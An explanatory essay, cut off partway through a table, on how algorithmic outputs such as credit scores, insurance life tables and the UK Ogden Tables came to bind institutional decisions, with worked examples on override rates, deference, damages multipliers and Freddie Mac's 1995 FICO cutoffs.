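# How algorithmic outputs came to carry binding institutional authority

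## What it means for a calculated output to bind

An algorithmic output is the number, category, instruction or text that a calculating procedure returns, whether it is carried out by hand or by computer. Institutions have relied on such outputs for centuries. Insurers priced policies from life tables, lenders ranked borrowers by credit score, parole boards consulted tables of past reoffending, and pilots, drivers and traders took guidance from machines. More recently, officials have turned to language models, AI systems that produce text in response to written prompts. Institutions introduced most of these procedures to help a person decide, but many of the outputs ended up settling the decision, sometimes because a law required it and sometimes without any such law.

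"Settling the decision" covers several arrangements, which a single credit application can illustrate. Suppose a woman applies for a credit card. The bank's scoring system gives her a score of 695, and the bank's cutoff, the score at which the treatment of a case changes, is 700.

The bank may treat the score as *information*. A loan officer sees 695 next to the applicant's income and payment history, and can weigh it or ignore it without explaining why. Or the system may display a *recommendation*, "decline", which the officer can reject as easily as accept. A stricter bank makes the refusal a *default*, which takes effect unless the officer writes down reasons for approving the card and perhaps gets a supervisor to sign them. Or the bank may make the cutoff a *rule*, so that the system sends the refusal letter and no employee can stop it.

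The score is 695 in every case, but the officer has to do more in some cases than in others to reach a different answer. Real banks mix these arrangements. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits and supervises many banks, describes how in its *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007). Some banks set score ranges in which the system approves or declines automatically, and some set a range in which a person reviews the file. Under the same scoring system, a 550 can therefore decide the application, while a 695 only informs the officer's decision.

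### Formal and de facto authority

An output has formal authority when a law, regulation or contract requires people to follow it, and de facto authority when officials are free to depart from it but almost never do.

US law on pre-screened card offers is a clear example of formal authority, because the output binds the bank. A bank that mails out offers using criteria fixed in advance must largely stand by those criteria when customers accept. The FDIC manual gives an example with a cutoff score of 700. If a customer's score has fallen to 695 by the time she accepts, the bank can most likely refuse her. If it has fallen from 780 to 704, the bank still has to issue the card, despite the 76-point drop.

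De facto authority is harder to see, and economists have modeled how it arises between people. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes the right to decide from effective control over decisions. In the model, a superior holds the right to decide and a subordinate proposes projects. The superior learns enough to judge the options with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. An informed superior picks what she prefers. An uninformed one approves whatever an informed subordinate suggests, because choosing blindly could turn out worse. The subordinate's proposal therefore goes through unexamined in (1 − *E*) × *e* of cases, although the superior could have overruled any of them. Overloading the superior lowers *E*, which gives the subordinate more effective control without anyone having decided to transfer it.

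A scoring system can take the subordinate's place in the model. It returns an answer for nearly every file, so *e* is close to 1 and the output settles roughly 1 − *E* of the files. An officer with time to study three files in ten leaves the other seven to the score. The analogy is loose, because the subordinate in the model has his own interests and knows the payoffs, whereas a score only estimates them. But it explains why an officer can keep the right to overrule the score even as control over decisions passes to it.

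Formal authority can also exist with very little control behind it. Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, recounts that a US flood control act of 1936 required the Army Corps of Engineers to find that benefits exceeded costs before any flood-control project could go ahead. The ratio was formally decisive, but the Corps and its rival, the Bureau of Reclamation, counted benefits differently. When both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California, a presidential directive made the choice of builder depend on the balance between irrigation and flood-control benefits. The agencies' calculations contradicted each other. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight went on for more than a decade. The calculation could not settle the dispute, despite its formal authority, because nobody had fixed the procedure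 for making it.

The ordinary credit cutoff is the opposite case. No statute obliges a bank to reject the applicant who scores 695, and officers may depart from the score, but regulators discourage them from doing so often. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, listed "excessive overrides" as an improper practice in *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), and the FDIC warns in its manual that a high volume of overrides "is equivalent to having no cut-off score".

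Some newer laws guarantee only that people are free to depart from an output. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard or override its output. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) observes that this standard concerns capability, and that a regulator can verify it no better than a client can. Finding out whether overseers use that capability requires looking at their behaviour.

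### The signs of authority

The override rate is the easiest sign to measure. It is the share of decisions in which the responsible person departs from the output, and the FDIC manual splits it by direction. The low-side rate is the share of applicants below the cutoff who get credit anyway, and the high-side rate is the share above it whom the bank refuses. If 400 of 1,000 applicants fall below the cutoff, and officers approve 20 of them and refuse 6 of the other 600, the low-side rate is 5%, the high-side rate is 1%, and the overall rate is 2.6%. The overall rate does not show that officers override refusals at five times the rate they override approvals.

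The reasons for overrides matter as much as their direction. The manual distinguishes overrides based on facts the score left out, on a special management policy, and on someone's judgment. An officer who applies a management policy is replacing one rule with another, so a bank where most overrides are of this kind could have a respectable override rate but hardly any independent judgment.

An override can also burden the person who makes it. FDIC examiners expect banks to track loans approved as exceptions and compare their performance with that of ordinary loans, partly to hold staff accountable. Banks often keep the exception code on a loan even after the condition that triggered it has gone. Our officer who approves the card at 695 therefore leaves a marked file. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, applies a similar point to institutions,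 arguing that oversight works only if the organisation is willing to bear the burden of an override. Such burdens do not always stop people from overriding a score, though. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites research on a child welfare hotline whose workers were less likely to follow a score when it misestimated the risk, even where departing from it needed a supervisor's approval.

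The officer is more likely to be blamed for one of the two possible errors than for the other. If the officer approves the applicant and she defaults, the bank has a bad loan with an exception code on it. If the officer declines her and she would have repaid, nobody finds out, because, as the sociologist Akos Rona-Tas notes, lenders have no repayment record for people they refused. In *Predicting the Future*, Rona-Tas (2020) adds that good customers, or the investors who buy the loans, bear much of the cost of errors in consumer scoring. When the only errors that come to light are those officers make by overriding the output, they stop overriding it without being told to.

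The last sign is whether the affected person can contest the output. Rona-Tas points out that lenders can disregard a score whenever it suits them but borrowers cannot, so the 695 may bind the applicant while only advising the bank. Counting appeals is a poor test of whether people can contest an output because, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns, they may not file if they do not know the procedure or fear the consequences. The paper recommends checking whether an appeal leads to a fresh examination by someone else.

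### Why a high acceptance rate does not prove deference

Officials in Spain accept about 95% of the scores from one risk tool, but that figure also counts any case where the official would have reached the same decision alone, which is not deference. The relevant measure is the deference rate, the share of cases in which the output prevailed among those where the official alone would have decided differently.

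Assume that officials override only where they disagree. Write *o* for the override rate and *d* for the rate of independent disagreement, both as shares of all cases. The output then prevails over a contrary judgment in *d* − *o* of cases, and

deference rate = (*d* − *o*) ÷ *d* = 1 − (*o* ÷ *d*).

The figures below are invented for illustration. Each row is an office that handles 1,000 files and overrides the output in 50 of them.

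| Files in which officials alone would have disagreed | Files in which the output prevailed over them | Deference rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (5%) | 0 | 0% |
| 100 (10%) | 50 | 50% |
| 400 (40%) | 350 | 87.5% |

All three offices would report the same 95% acceptance rate. Officials in the top row overrode the output every time they wanted to, while those in the bottom row gave up seven times out of eight.

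*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines the same quantity for AI systems as the "reliance level", the probability that a decision-maker chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. The assumption behind the shortcut formula looks reasonable for ordinary advice, because very few people in the experiments of *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) changed their decision after learning that the machine agreed with them. The assumption fails when officials are ordered to override the output, as with the bank's policy overrides.

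The hardest quantity to measure is *d*, because offices log their overrides but rarely log what the official would have done without the output, and it is too late to ask once the official has seen the score. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) addresses this problem in an experiment on apartment prices. A final guess close to the model's figure may mean that the participant moved a long way toward it, or that she started there. Collecting a guess beforehand makes it possible to compute the "weight of advice", the distance the person moved divided by the distance she could have moved. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a model price of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of 0.5. An office could also record the official's judgment before showing the output, a practice that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists among known safeguards,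 along with requiring written reasons for agreement as well as for disagreement.

A score's influence can also be measured without a prior guess. Lee and colleagues built two equally defensible models to score applicants to a selective US university. The models were about equally accurate but put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Across 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. These officers treated the score purely as information. No threshold depended on it, and they faced no penalty for departing from it. The experiment measured only the effect of the difference between the two scores, so officers could still have responded to whatever both models agreed on.

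Frequent deference is sensible if the output is right more often than the official when the two disagree. Guo and colleagues therefore distinguish the loss caused by deferring too much or too little from the loss caused by deferring in the wrong cases. Two officers may both defer half the time, but one may do so when the score is better than her own judgment and the other when it is worse.

### Three mechanisms and a rival

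Part of the reason officials give way to a number they are free to reject is older than computers. The German sociologist Max Weber described modern bureaucracy as rule by general, written rules, in which people obey the office and not the person who occupies it. An official acts with the institution's authority when he follows the rule, but has to rely on his own when he departs from it. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, place algorithms in this tradition as machines for making and applying categories, with the difference that people often cannot see the categories they are put in.

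Porter explains why an institution would want its rule to be a calculation. "Mechanical objectivity" is the ideal of reaching conclusions by explicit rules that leave no room for personal judgment, and Porter argues that it is a response to distrust. A profession turns to calculation when it is exposed to distrust and lacks the standing to keep its discretion. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants insisted that numbers alone mislead and that the public needed their interpretation. They largely lost, and the profession set up its own standards board to keep a government agency from dictating everything. Economists who do cost-benefit analysis have what Porter calls "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence". Others let them take part in the decision because they supposedly add nothing of their own.

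These ideas suggest three more specific mechanisms. The first is *liability shifting*, in which following the output protects the decision-maker from blame or legal claims, while departing from it exposes them. Porter's accountants faced this risk, since an auditor who volunteered a favourable opinion that proved wrong could expect lawsuits from investors. Credit scoring protects lenders in a similar way. Ochigame (2020), in *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness*, cites research on how the scorecard seller Fair, Isaac & Company helped to establish statistical scoring in the 1970s as the way for lenders to show compliance with anti-discrimination law. If this mechanism is at work, decision-makers should depart from the output less often in the direction that would bring blame than in the other, and this pattern should change when the rules on blame change.

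*Standardization* means that many organisations adopt the same output so that they can compare, trade, audit or coordinate their decisions. Farrell and Fourcade give the example of grain, lumber and meat, which merchants could trade at scale only after someone had turned them into abstract grades. After the Kings River affair, uniform methods seemed the only way to stop US agencies from repeating the dispute. With standardization, the pressure to use an output comes from outside the organisation. A lender may have a low opinion of a score but still need it because the investor who buys the loans asks for it. An organisation that departs from the standard is at a disadvantage even when it is right, because the other parties cannot interpret its decision.

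*Deskilling* means that people lose, or no longer learn, the skill they would need to decide without the output or to check it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, *E* falls and stays low. This lasting fall distinguishes deskilling from overload, which looks the same in the override statistics. An overloaded officer can use her judgment again when she has fewer files, but extra time alone won't enable an officer to assess a borrower without a score if she has never done it. If deskilling is occurring, overrides should become rarer as the people trained before the system retire, and the office should struggle when the system goes down.

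A simpler rival explanation is that outputs gained authority because they were more accurate than expert judgment, and it has serious evidence behind it. Actuarial prediction applies a fixed rule based on recorded frequencies in past cases, instead of judging each case individually. Psychologists have compared the two methods since Paul Meehl's 1954 book on the subject. Rona-Tas reports a 2000 meta-analysis of 136 studies, which covered outcomes ranging from academic performance to criminal recidivism. The statistical models matched or outperformed the experts in all but 6% of the studies.

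Rona-Tas is nonetheless sceptical that accuracy explains who uses algorithms. Banks score applicants for modest consumer loans, but convene a committee when a corporation wants millions. Many colleges admit undergraduates by formula but hire professors after long discussion. If institutions deferred to algorithms for their accuracy, one would expect them to rely more on calculation when more is at stake. This objection is good but probably not decisive. An actuarial rule needs many similar past cases, and a bank has millions of card accounts to learn from but relatively few multimillion-dollar loans. Cost also affects the choice, since a rough estimate that costs almost nothing may be worth having even if a careful officer would do better.

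Accuracy and the three mechanisms can also operate together, so they are hard to tell apart in a single case, but their effects differ over time. If people defer to an output because it is accurate, evidence of accuracy should come before the deference, and a run of visible errors should weaken the deference. Liability, standardization and deskilling can all keep an output in force after its users know that it is wrong. Accuracy also does not guarantee authority. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on risk scores in criminal courts and conclude that the scores have meaningful predictive power, but that judges often override them and that their effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions has so far been modest at most.

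## Life tables in insurance and in court damages

A life table follows a group of people of the same age and lists how many are still alive after each year. Insurers use it to set premiums and to check that they hold enough money for future claims. Courts use it to turn a lifetime of lost income or nursing costs into a single sum. A Massachusetts statute imposed such tables on insurers in 1858, while English judges resisted them for decades and then adopted them largely on their own initiative.

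### From deaths to money

Suppose 1,000 people aged 70 each buy a three-year policy that pays £1,000 at the end of the year in which the holder dies. The figures in this life table are invented.

| Year | Alive at the start | Deaths in the year | Alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20 | 980 |
| 2 | 980 | 30 | 950 |
| 3 | 950 | 50 | 900 |

The insurer expects to pay £20,000 at the end of the first year, £30,000 at the end of the second and £50,000 at the end of the third. If it earns 4% interest, it needs £91,417 today to cover all three payments. Policyholders pay the same *premium* at the start of each year while they are alive, so a premium of £1 from each is worth 1,000 + 980/1.04 + 950/1.04² = £2,821 today. Dividing £91,417 by 2,821 gives an annual premium of £32.41, before expenses and profit.

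That premium is more than the insurer needs in the first year, when few people die, and less than it needs in the third. First-year premiums grow with interest to £33,707, and the insurer pays £20,000 in claims. It must keep the remaining £13,707 as a *reserve*, rather than take it as profit, to pay later claims that later premiums won't cover. An insurer that spent the reserve could still pay every claim in the second year but would run out of money in the third.

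The reserve an insurer needs depends heavily on the life table it uses. If it expects 20% more deaths in the second and third years, the reserve needed after the first year rises from £13,707 to £28,908. A company holding £20,000 would be solvent under the original table but not under the revised one, so whoever chooses the table can decide whether the company stays in business.

A court needs one more figure, the *multiplier*, by which it multiplies a yearly loss to get a lump sum:

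multiplier = Σ *p*ₜ ÷ (1 + *r*)ᵗ

Here *p*ₜ is the claimant's chance of being alive *t* years from now, and *r* is the discount rate, the return the court assumes the claimant will earn on the money after tax and inflation. If a 70-year-old from the table above will lose £10,000 at the end of each of the next three years and the discount rate is 4%, the multiplier is 0.98/1.04 + 0.95/1.04² + 0.90/1.04³ = 2.62, and the award is £26,200.

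### Discretion in London, a fixed table in Boston

The astronomer Edmond Halley published a paper on mortality tables in 1693, but insurers were slow to adopt such methods, according to The Actuary's *The History of Actuarial Science*. The Amicable, a London life insurer, refused to admit James Dodson because he was over 45. Dodson's work on level premiums later led to a way to calculate a premium for any age, which makes a flat age limit unnecessary.

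By the 1850s British insurers had many life tables and a profession to interpret them. In 1853 a select committee of the House of Commons asked how far the public could rely on life insurers' financial reports. The actuary Samuel Ingall answered that the best security was character. Porter recounts that British actuaries in this period successfully resisted outside pressure to state the criteria behind their decisions. American accountants lost a similar argument about eighty years later.

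The actuaries' position was self-serving, but they had a sound argument. A company that accepts only healthy applicants will see fewer deaths than one that accepts almost anybody, so a single table would misstate the reserves of at least one of them. Parliament eventually settled for requiring insurers, under the Life Assurance Companies Act of 1870, to disclose the table and interest rate behind their valuations, but let them choose both.

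Massachusetts took the opposite approach, largely because of the mathematician Elizur Wright. In 1852 an insurance broker handed Wright an advertising booklet, and he quickly saw that no company could keep its promises and stay solvent (Philippine Insurance Commission, 2022). Wright published tables for American insurers in 1853 and lobbied legislators to make companies follow the mathematics, according to *Connecting with the 'father' of American life insurance* by MassMutual, one of the companies he wanted to regulate.

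The law passed in 1858, and Wright became an insurance commissioner. The law required companies to hold reserves for the benefit of policyholders, and an 1861 law forbade anyone to appropriate them. An insurer could not sell policies in the state unless its assets covered the reserves calculated by the method above. The Insurance Commission reports that this requirement forced at least one company out of the market.

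For this test, Massachusetts chose the "Actuaries'" or Combined Experience Table with 4% interest. *Notes on Life Insurance*, an American textbook, explains that the table appeared in 1843 and drew on the records of seventeen English companies. British insurers had therefore supplied the data for a binding American standard while their actuaries were arguing against one at home.

Other states also adopted valuation standards, but many chose a different mortality table and interest rate from Massachusetts. New York adopted an English table with 5% interest in 1866, and replaced it two years later with the American Experience Table at 4.5%. By the end of 1870 six more states had followed New York, and four used the same standard as Massachusetts. A company could in principle be solvent under New York's standard and insolvent under Massachusetts's on the same day. Within each state, though,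 the commissioner and the company would now get the same answer from the same books, which Ingall's appeal to character could not ensure.

A mortality table adopted by a legislature can still be inaccurate. If people begin to live longer, a life insurer using an old table will hold too much money, and a company that pays lifetime pensions will hold too little. States have dealt with this by prescribing new tables for new policies. For accidental-death benefits, OregonLaws' *ORS 733.306* keeps policies issued before 1961 on the Inter-Company Double Indemnity Mortality Table and lets insurers choose between that table and another for policies issued from 1961 to 1965. An outdated table can therefore keep its formal authority for as long as the old policies last.

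US regulators have since given company actuaries back some of the discretion that Ingall defended. Under *principle-based reserving*, which states began to apply in 2017 and which became mandatory for most new life policies in 2020, an insurer models its future claims and can use death rates from its own records. The less data it has, the more weight it must give to an industry table. It must also add safety margins, and a prescribed formula still sets a minimum reserve. The actuaries have to document how they use their discretion.

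### From astrology to the starting point

No English statute required judges to use life tables in personal injury cases, and judges long discouraged their use. *Knauer v Ministry of Justice* (Neuberger and Hale, 2016), a UK Supreme Court judgment, describes the older attitude. In a case from around 1970, Lord Pearson objected that actuarial evidence would give "a false appearance of accuracy and precision" to what was largely guesswork. He preferred the experience of judges and barristers. Barristers learned to halve the victim's life expectancy and add one year, up to a maximum of 16 to 18.

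This rule of thumb gave better results than the Supreme Court judges' description of it as "wholly unscientific" suggests. The actuaries Owen and Shier (1986), in *The Actuary in Damages Cases*, put the life expectancy of a 40-year-old man at about 32 years, for which the rule gives a multiplier of 17. Courts at the time assumed a return of 4% to 5%. At 4.5%, a loss lasting exactly 32 years has a multiplier of 16.8, so the rule was nearly right at that rate, but it could not adjust if the rate changed. At 3%, the same loss has a multiplier of 20.4, about a fifth higher.

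In 1984 a working party of lawyers and actuaries under the barrister Michael Ogden published ready-made multipliers, now known as the Ogden Tables. Ogden insisted that the notes be clear to "the most stupid circuit judge in the country", as the current chairman recalls in the Government Actuary's Department's *Actuarial Tables* (2020). To use the tables, a judge would need to know the claimant's age and sex and the discount rate, but no actuarial mathematics.

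In *Auty v National Coal Board*, Lord Justice Oliver remarked in the Court of Appeal that an actuary's predictions of individual behaviour, or of economic and political events, could be only slightly more accurate than an astrologer's, and would almost certainly be less entertaining. The remark became famous as a dismissal of the profession, but Owen and Shier make clear that the evidence in question was about future inflation. Oliver's doubts were reasonable on that subject, since life tables contain no information about prices.

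Lord Justice Waller, another judge in the case, made the more basic mistake of treating life expectancy as if everybody lived to the average age and then died. The formula for the multiplier instead counts the chance of survival year by year, because early and late deaths don't cancel out once the court discounts later payments.

The House of Lords changed its approach to the discount rate in 1998 in *Wells v Wells*, which concerned three seriously injured claimants. The government had begun to sell index-linked stock, which protects investors from inflation. According to the Law Gazette, the working party accepted the argument that such stock lets a court match a lump sum almost exactly to the loss, and the Law Commission agreed. The Lords agreed that injured people should not have to gamble on shares and moved to a rate of 3%, according to the case summary *Wells v Wells; Thomas v Brighton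 Health Authority; etc*.

Lord Lloyd then said that a judge need not be "a slave to the tables", but that they should now be "the starting-point, rather than a check", and that judges should be slow to depart from them on impressionistic grounds. Judges had needed a reason to rely on the tables before *Wells*, and now they needed a reason not to. The multiplier became a default, like the bank's refusal that takes effect unless an officer justifies an exception.

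Parliament had already tried to make the tables easier to use. Section 10 of the Civil Evidence Act 1995, headed *Admissibility and proof of Ogden Tables*, provided that lawyers could put them in evidence by producing the official copy. But three months after *Wells*, an MP was still asking ministers about implementing the section (Hansard, 1998). The Law Gazette credited the Lords with ending the "absurd need" to call an actuary just to prove the tables.

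The tables later helped overturn binding precedent. In *Knauer*, a prison employee had died from asbestos exposure, and her widower claimed for the loss of her income and services. Two House of Lords decisions from before the tables required courts to calculate the multiplier from the date of death. This reduced the award as if he had received the money when she died, although he would get nothing until after the trial. The difference in his case was £52,808. Actuarial calculation had made the error in this method plain, and Neuberger and Hale abandoned it, giving the adoption of the Ogden Tables as one of the main reasons.

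### How far judges depart from the tables

The multiplier combines a discount rate with a set of survival chances, and judges have different amounts of freedom over the two. The rate has formal authority because legislation fixes it. The Damages Act 1996 lets a court use another rate if a party shows that it would be more appropriate, but as of 2020 the Government Actuary's Department knew of no reported case in which a court had agreed to do so.

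That near-absolute deference matters a great deal because the three UK jurisdictions had different rates in 2020. The following awards are for a 40-year-old man who needs £50,000 of care a year for life, and all assume the same chances of survival.

| Jurisdiction, July 2020 | Discount rate | Multiplier | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland | −0.75% | 54.10 | £2,705,000 |
| England and Wales | −0.25% | 47.63 | £2,381,500 |
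| Northern Ireland | +2.5% | 26.35 | £1,317,500 |

The Scottish award is more than double the Northern Irish one. A single rate of +0.5% now applies across the UK, according to the Government Actuary's Department's *Ogden tables* (web page, 2011, last updated January 2025). At that rate the same man would receive £1,991,000. A policy decision about investment returns can change the award far more than any plausible disagreement about mortality, even though the table appears to describe how long people live.

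Judges have more discretion over life expectancy, and they use it mainly for medical reasons. If a claimant is "atypical", the court makes a new calculation for that person. For example, if a brain injury causes epilepsy and shortens a claimant's life by five years, the court may use the multiplier for somebody five years older. Courts have generally refused to hear expert evidence about smoking, drinking or weight alone, reasoning that the average already includes people with good and bad habits.

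This is a weak argument if accuracy is the aim, since an average that includes smokers still overstates how long a smoker will live. The courts' other reasons are more practical. Keoghs' *The Ogden Tables and the postcode problem* (2026) reports that they have consistently resisted regional or updated multipliers because they fear complexity, extra litigation and inconsistent awards. They do so despite a large gap in male life expectancy at birth, which is 73.2 years in the most deprived parts of England and 83.6 in the least deprived. Keoghs is a law firm writing for insurers, who would gain from lower multipliers, but it also warns them that claimants could use the same kind of evidence to argue for higher ones. Insurers and claimants therefore both have some reason to keep the average.

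The tables also stay in force after their forecasts prove wrong. The seventh edition, published in 2011, assumed that life expectancy would rise faster than it did. When the eighth edition replaced it in 2020, predicted life expectancy for some older claimants fell by as much as 8% to 9%. Until then, defendants and their insurers had paid larger awards because of the overestimates, and claimants did not have to repay the excess because lump-sum awards are final.

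Departures are more contentious when courts estimate lost earnings. A judge reduces the multiplier for the risk of being out of work, using factors that depend on age, sex, education, employment and disability. For a 35-year-old Welsh woman with A-levels who was working before her accident, the basic multiplier to age 68 is 33.59. A factor of 0.86 reduces it to 28.89 for the career she would have had. The factor for a disabled woman in work, 0.44, reduces it to 14.78 for the career she can still expect. The court values both careers and awards her the difference.

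The data behind these factors date from 1998 to 2003 and classify people only as disabled or not disabled, however severe the impairment. Judges can adjust the factor for a particular claimant, or make a broad estimate if the evidence is too thin for a calculation. The Government Actuary's Department calls adjustments "difficult and controversial" and advises keeping them modest. *Future Imperfect*, an article from the barristers' set Devereux Chambers, describes a drive towards mathematical certainty since *Wells*. It quotes the complaint that a judge whose case does not fit the statistics must either make "an apparently arbitrary adjustment" or decline to use them.

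People from both sides of these disputes write the tables. The working party for the eighth edition included representatives of claimants' lawyers, insurers' lawyers and the National Health Service, which pays many of the largest awards. A lawyer who attacks the standard multiplier is therefore attacking figures that their own side helped to settle, and both parties need a predictable number to agree a sum without a trial. This gives the tables a source of authority that Wright's law did not need.

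### Tables that separate the sexes

Women live longer than men on average, so life tables that separate the sexes predict lifespan better than tables that combine them. Courts in the United States and Europe have nevertheless restricted how institutions may use the difference.

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power made its female employees contribute almost 15% more than men to the same pension scheme, because it expected to pay them for longer. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that this was sex discrimination in employment. The Court accepted that the life tables were correct about women as a group, but the law protected individuals, and many of the women who paid more would not live longer than the average man. But the Court refused to make the employer refund past contributions, partly because pension administrators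 relying on standard tables had reasonably thought the practice lawful, and partly because sudden liabilities could damage pension funds.

*Manhart* concerned employers, but the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on insurers directly in *Test-Achats* (2011), a case brought by a Belgian consumer association. A 2004 directive prohibited insurers from charging men and women different premiums, but let member states allow differences based on accurate actuarial data. The Court struck down this exception, with effect from 21 December 2012, because it had no time limit and so worked against the directive's aim of equal treatment. The European Commission's guidelines later confirmed that insurers could still take sex into account when calculating reserves, so an insurer can use sex-specific life tables to estimate what it will owe but cannot charge a customer more because of their sex.

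*Test-Achats* covered insurance contracts but not damages, and the Ogden Tables still separate the sexes. For care costs, this favours women. At the current discount rate, the lifetime multiplier is 42.10 for a 40-year-old woman and 39.82 for a man of the same age, so she would receive £114,000 more if care costs £50,000 a year. For lost earnings, it can put women at a large disadvantage, because the reduction factors reflect time that women in the survey spent out of work, including time raising children. The factor for an employed, non-disabled man in his early twenties with few or no qualifications is 0.87. For a woman in the same position, whether or not she intended to have children, it is 0.69, which makes her multiplier about a fifth lower than his if they start from the same basic figure.

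## Credit scores in mortgage lending and European law

A credit score estimates how likely a borrower is to repay. Like a life table, it is based on records of similar people. A Massachusetts statute required insurers to use a life table, but American mortgage lenders came to depend on credit scores without such a statute. In July 1995 Freddie Mac, a company that buys mortgages from lenders, asked lenders to consider scores alongside their usual checks. Eight years later nearly every mortgage file contained a score, and a borrower with a score of 619 could expect different treatment from one with 620.

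### From repayment records to a cutoff

To build a scorecard, a lender starts with old loans whose outcomes it knows. In a hypothetical example, 3,000 borrowers repaid and 100 defaulted, so the odds of repayment are 30 to 1. The lender then splits the borrowers by something it knew about them when they applied.

| Missed a payment in the year before applying? | Repaid | Defaulted | Odds of repayment |
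|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2,400 | 40 | 60 to 1 |
| Yes | 600 | 60 | 10 to 1 |

To turn odds into points, the lender chooses a reference score and the number of points that will double the odds. If 600 means odds of 30 to 1 and every 20 points double them, then

score = 600 + 20 × log₂(odds ÷ 30).

A borrower with no missed payment gets 620, and one with a missed payment gets 568. Real scorecards add up points for several characteristics. Adding points amounts to multiplying odds, so the statistician has to correct for overlap between the characteristics. People who miss payments often have high card balances too, and counting both in full would penalize them twice for the same risk.

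A lender needs more than the score to decide whom to accept. If it gains $1,000 on a good loan and loses $20,000 on a bad one, it breaks even at 20 good loans for each bad one, which corresponds to a score of about 588. If it could recover more from defaulters and lost only $10,000 on each, it would break even at 10 to 1, or a score of 568. Lenders with different costs should therefore choose different cutoffs even if they all use the same score, so the arithmetic cannot explain why American mortgage lenders settled on the same few cutoffs.

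### One scorecard per lender, then one score for everyone

Fair, Isaac & Company began selling scorecards in the late 1950s. According to *From New Deal institutions to capital markets*, by the sociologist Martha Poon (2009), the firm built each scorecard from a single finance company's records and printed it on a card so that staff could add up an applicant's points by hand. Managers could raise or lower the cutoff to control how much risk their staff took. From the start, the same card could be an aid to the manager who set the cutoff and something close to a rule for the clerk who had to apply it.

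In the 1970s scoring also gained political support. The National Commission on Consumer Finance endorsed it in 1972, when Congress was worried about arbitrary lending decisions. *What Lenders See* (Poon 2012) calls credit scoring "a handmaiden of oversight and administrative law". A regulator can inspect a fixed formula much more easily than a loan officer's impression of an applicant.

Fair Isaac introduced the first modern FICO score in 1989. The score was based on the records of credit bureaus, which collect repayment histories from many lenders. It left out income and occupation because the bureaus could not cheaply keep that information up to date. Fair Isaac arranged for all three major US bureaus to sell a version of the score on a scale from 300 to 850. A general-purpose score may fit a particular lender's customers less well than a scorecard built from that lender's own loans. But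 lenders who looked up the same person would now see roughly the same number, as would anyone who later bought the loan.

Mortgage lenders were slow to take an interest in credit scores. The economic theory of the time held that borrowers default when their house is worth sufficiently less than their mortgage debt, whatever their credit history. Research on actual loans showed that credit history mattered a good deal, because people who lose their jobs or fall ill often cannot borrow enough to keep paying.

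### Freddie Mac's request of July 1995

The federal government created Freddie Mac and its rival Fannie Mae to keep money flowing into home loans. The companies buy mortgages from lenders and either hold them or pool them to back securities that they sell to investors, which is called securitization. Before they used credit scores, they issued thick books of guidelines describing which mortgages they would buy. Lenders interpreted the guidelines differently, and mortgage brokers, who earned commission on each loan, could edit the credit reports in an application. The companies kept adding rules to close these gaps. A former Fair Isaac specialist told Poon that the rules became so rigid that nobody who followed them to the letter would ever make a loan.

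Some firms tried to solve the problem with software that imitated experienced underwriters, the employees who assess loan applications. According to *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*, by Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, this approach failed. Underwriters used intuition in marginal cases, for example to decide whether a large deposit made up for heavy debts, and programmers struggled to turn that intuition into rules. The intuition was also less reliable than it seemed, because defaults are so rare that few underwriters had seen enough of them to learn which trade-offs were safe.

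Freddie Mac studied its loan records and found that borrowers with FICO scores below 620 were 18 times more likely to face foreclosure than those with scores above 660. On 11 July 1995, Michael Stamper, Freddie Mac's executive vice president for risk management, wrote to lenders with instructions that depended on the borrower's score.

| FICO score | Review that Freddie Mac asked for |
|---|---|
| Above 660 | Basic |
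| 620 to 660 | Comprehensive |
| Below 620 | Cautious, with a particularly detailed look at the borrower's credit history |

Lenders were asked to "supplement" their traditional review with scores, according to American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring*, a 1990s interview with the Freddie Mac executive Ann Schnare. She described scores as "an aid to manual underwriting", and most of the letter fits that description. The score determined how much work an underwriter did on a file. A score of 720 or more could help to justify debts somewhat above the usual limit, but only if the underwriter confirmed that the borrower's credit was excellent.

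For scores below 620, Stamper went further and told lenders to treat the score as a strong indicator that the borrower was not sufficiently willing to repay, unless there were extenuating circumstances. An underwriter could still approve such a borrower but now needed a reason, so refusal had become the default. Approving a borrower at 610 also took longer than approving one at 670, which gave a busy underwriter an incentive to refuse even without doubting the borrower.

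Fannie Mae adopted identical thresholds in October. Industry insiders told Poon that it had little choice. Once Freddie Mac was screening loans by score, lenders could offer the loans it rejected to Fannie Mae, whose guidelines did not screen them out. Fannie Mae would have faced this problem whether or not it thought scores were the best way to judge a borrower.

### How the supplement became a condition of sale

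Freddie Mac also produced a one-page worksheet that combined the FICO score with the other main facts about a loan. The worksheet assigned "risk units" to each fact, and a loan with a total of 15 or fewer met Freddie Mac's standards. Foote and colleagues applied it to three hypothetical loans. In the table, the loan-to-value ratio is the loan as a share of the house price, and the debt ratio is the share of the borrower's income that goes to the mortgage and other regular debts.

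| | Loan A | Loan B | Loan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan-to-value ratio | 90% (0) | 90% (0) | 99.5% (+13) |
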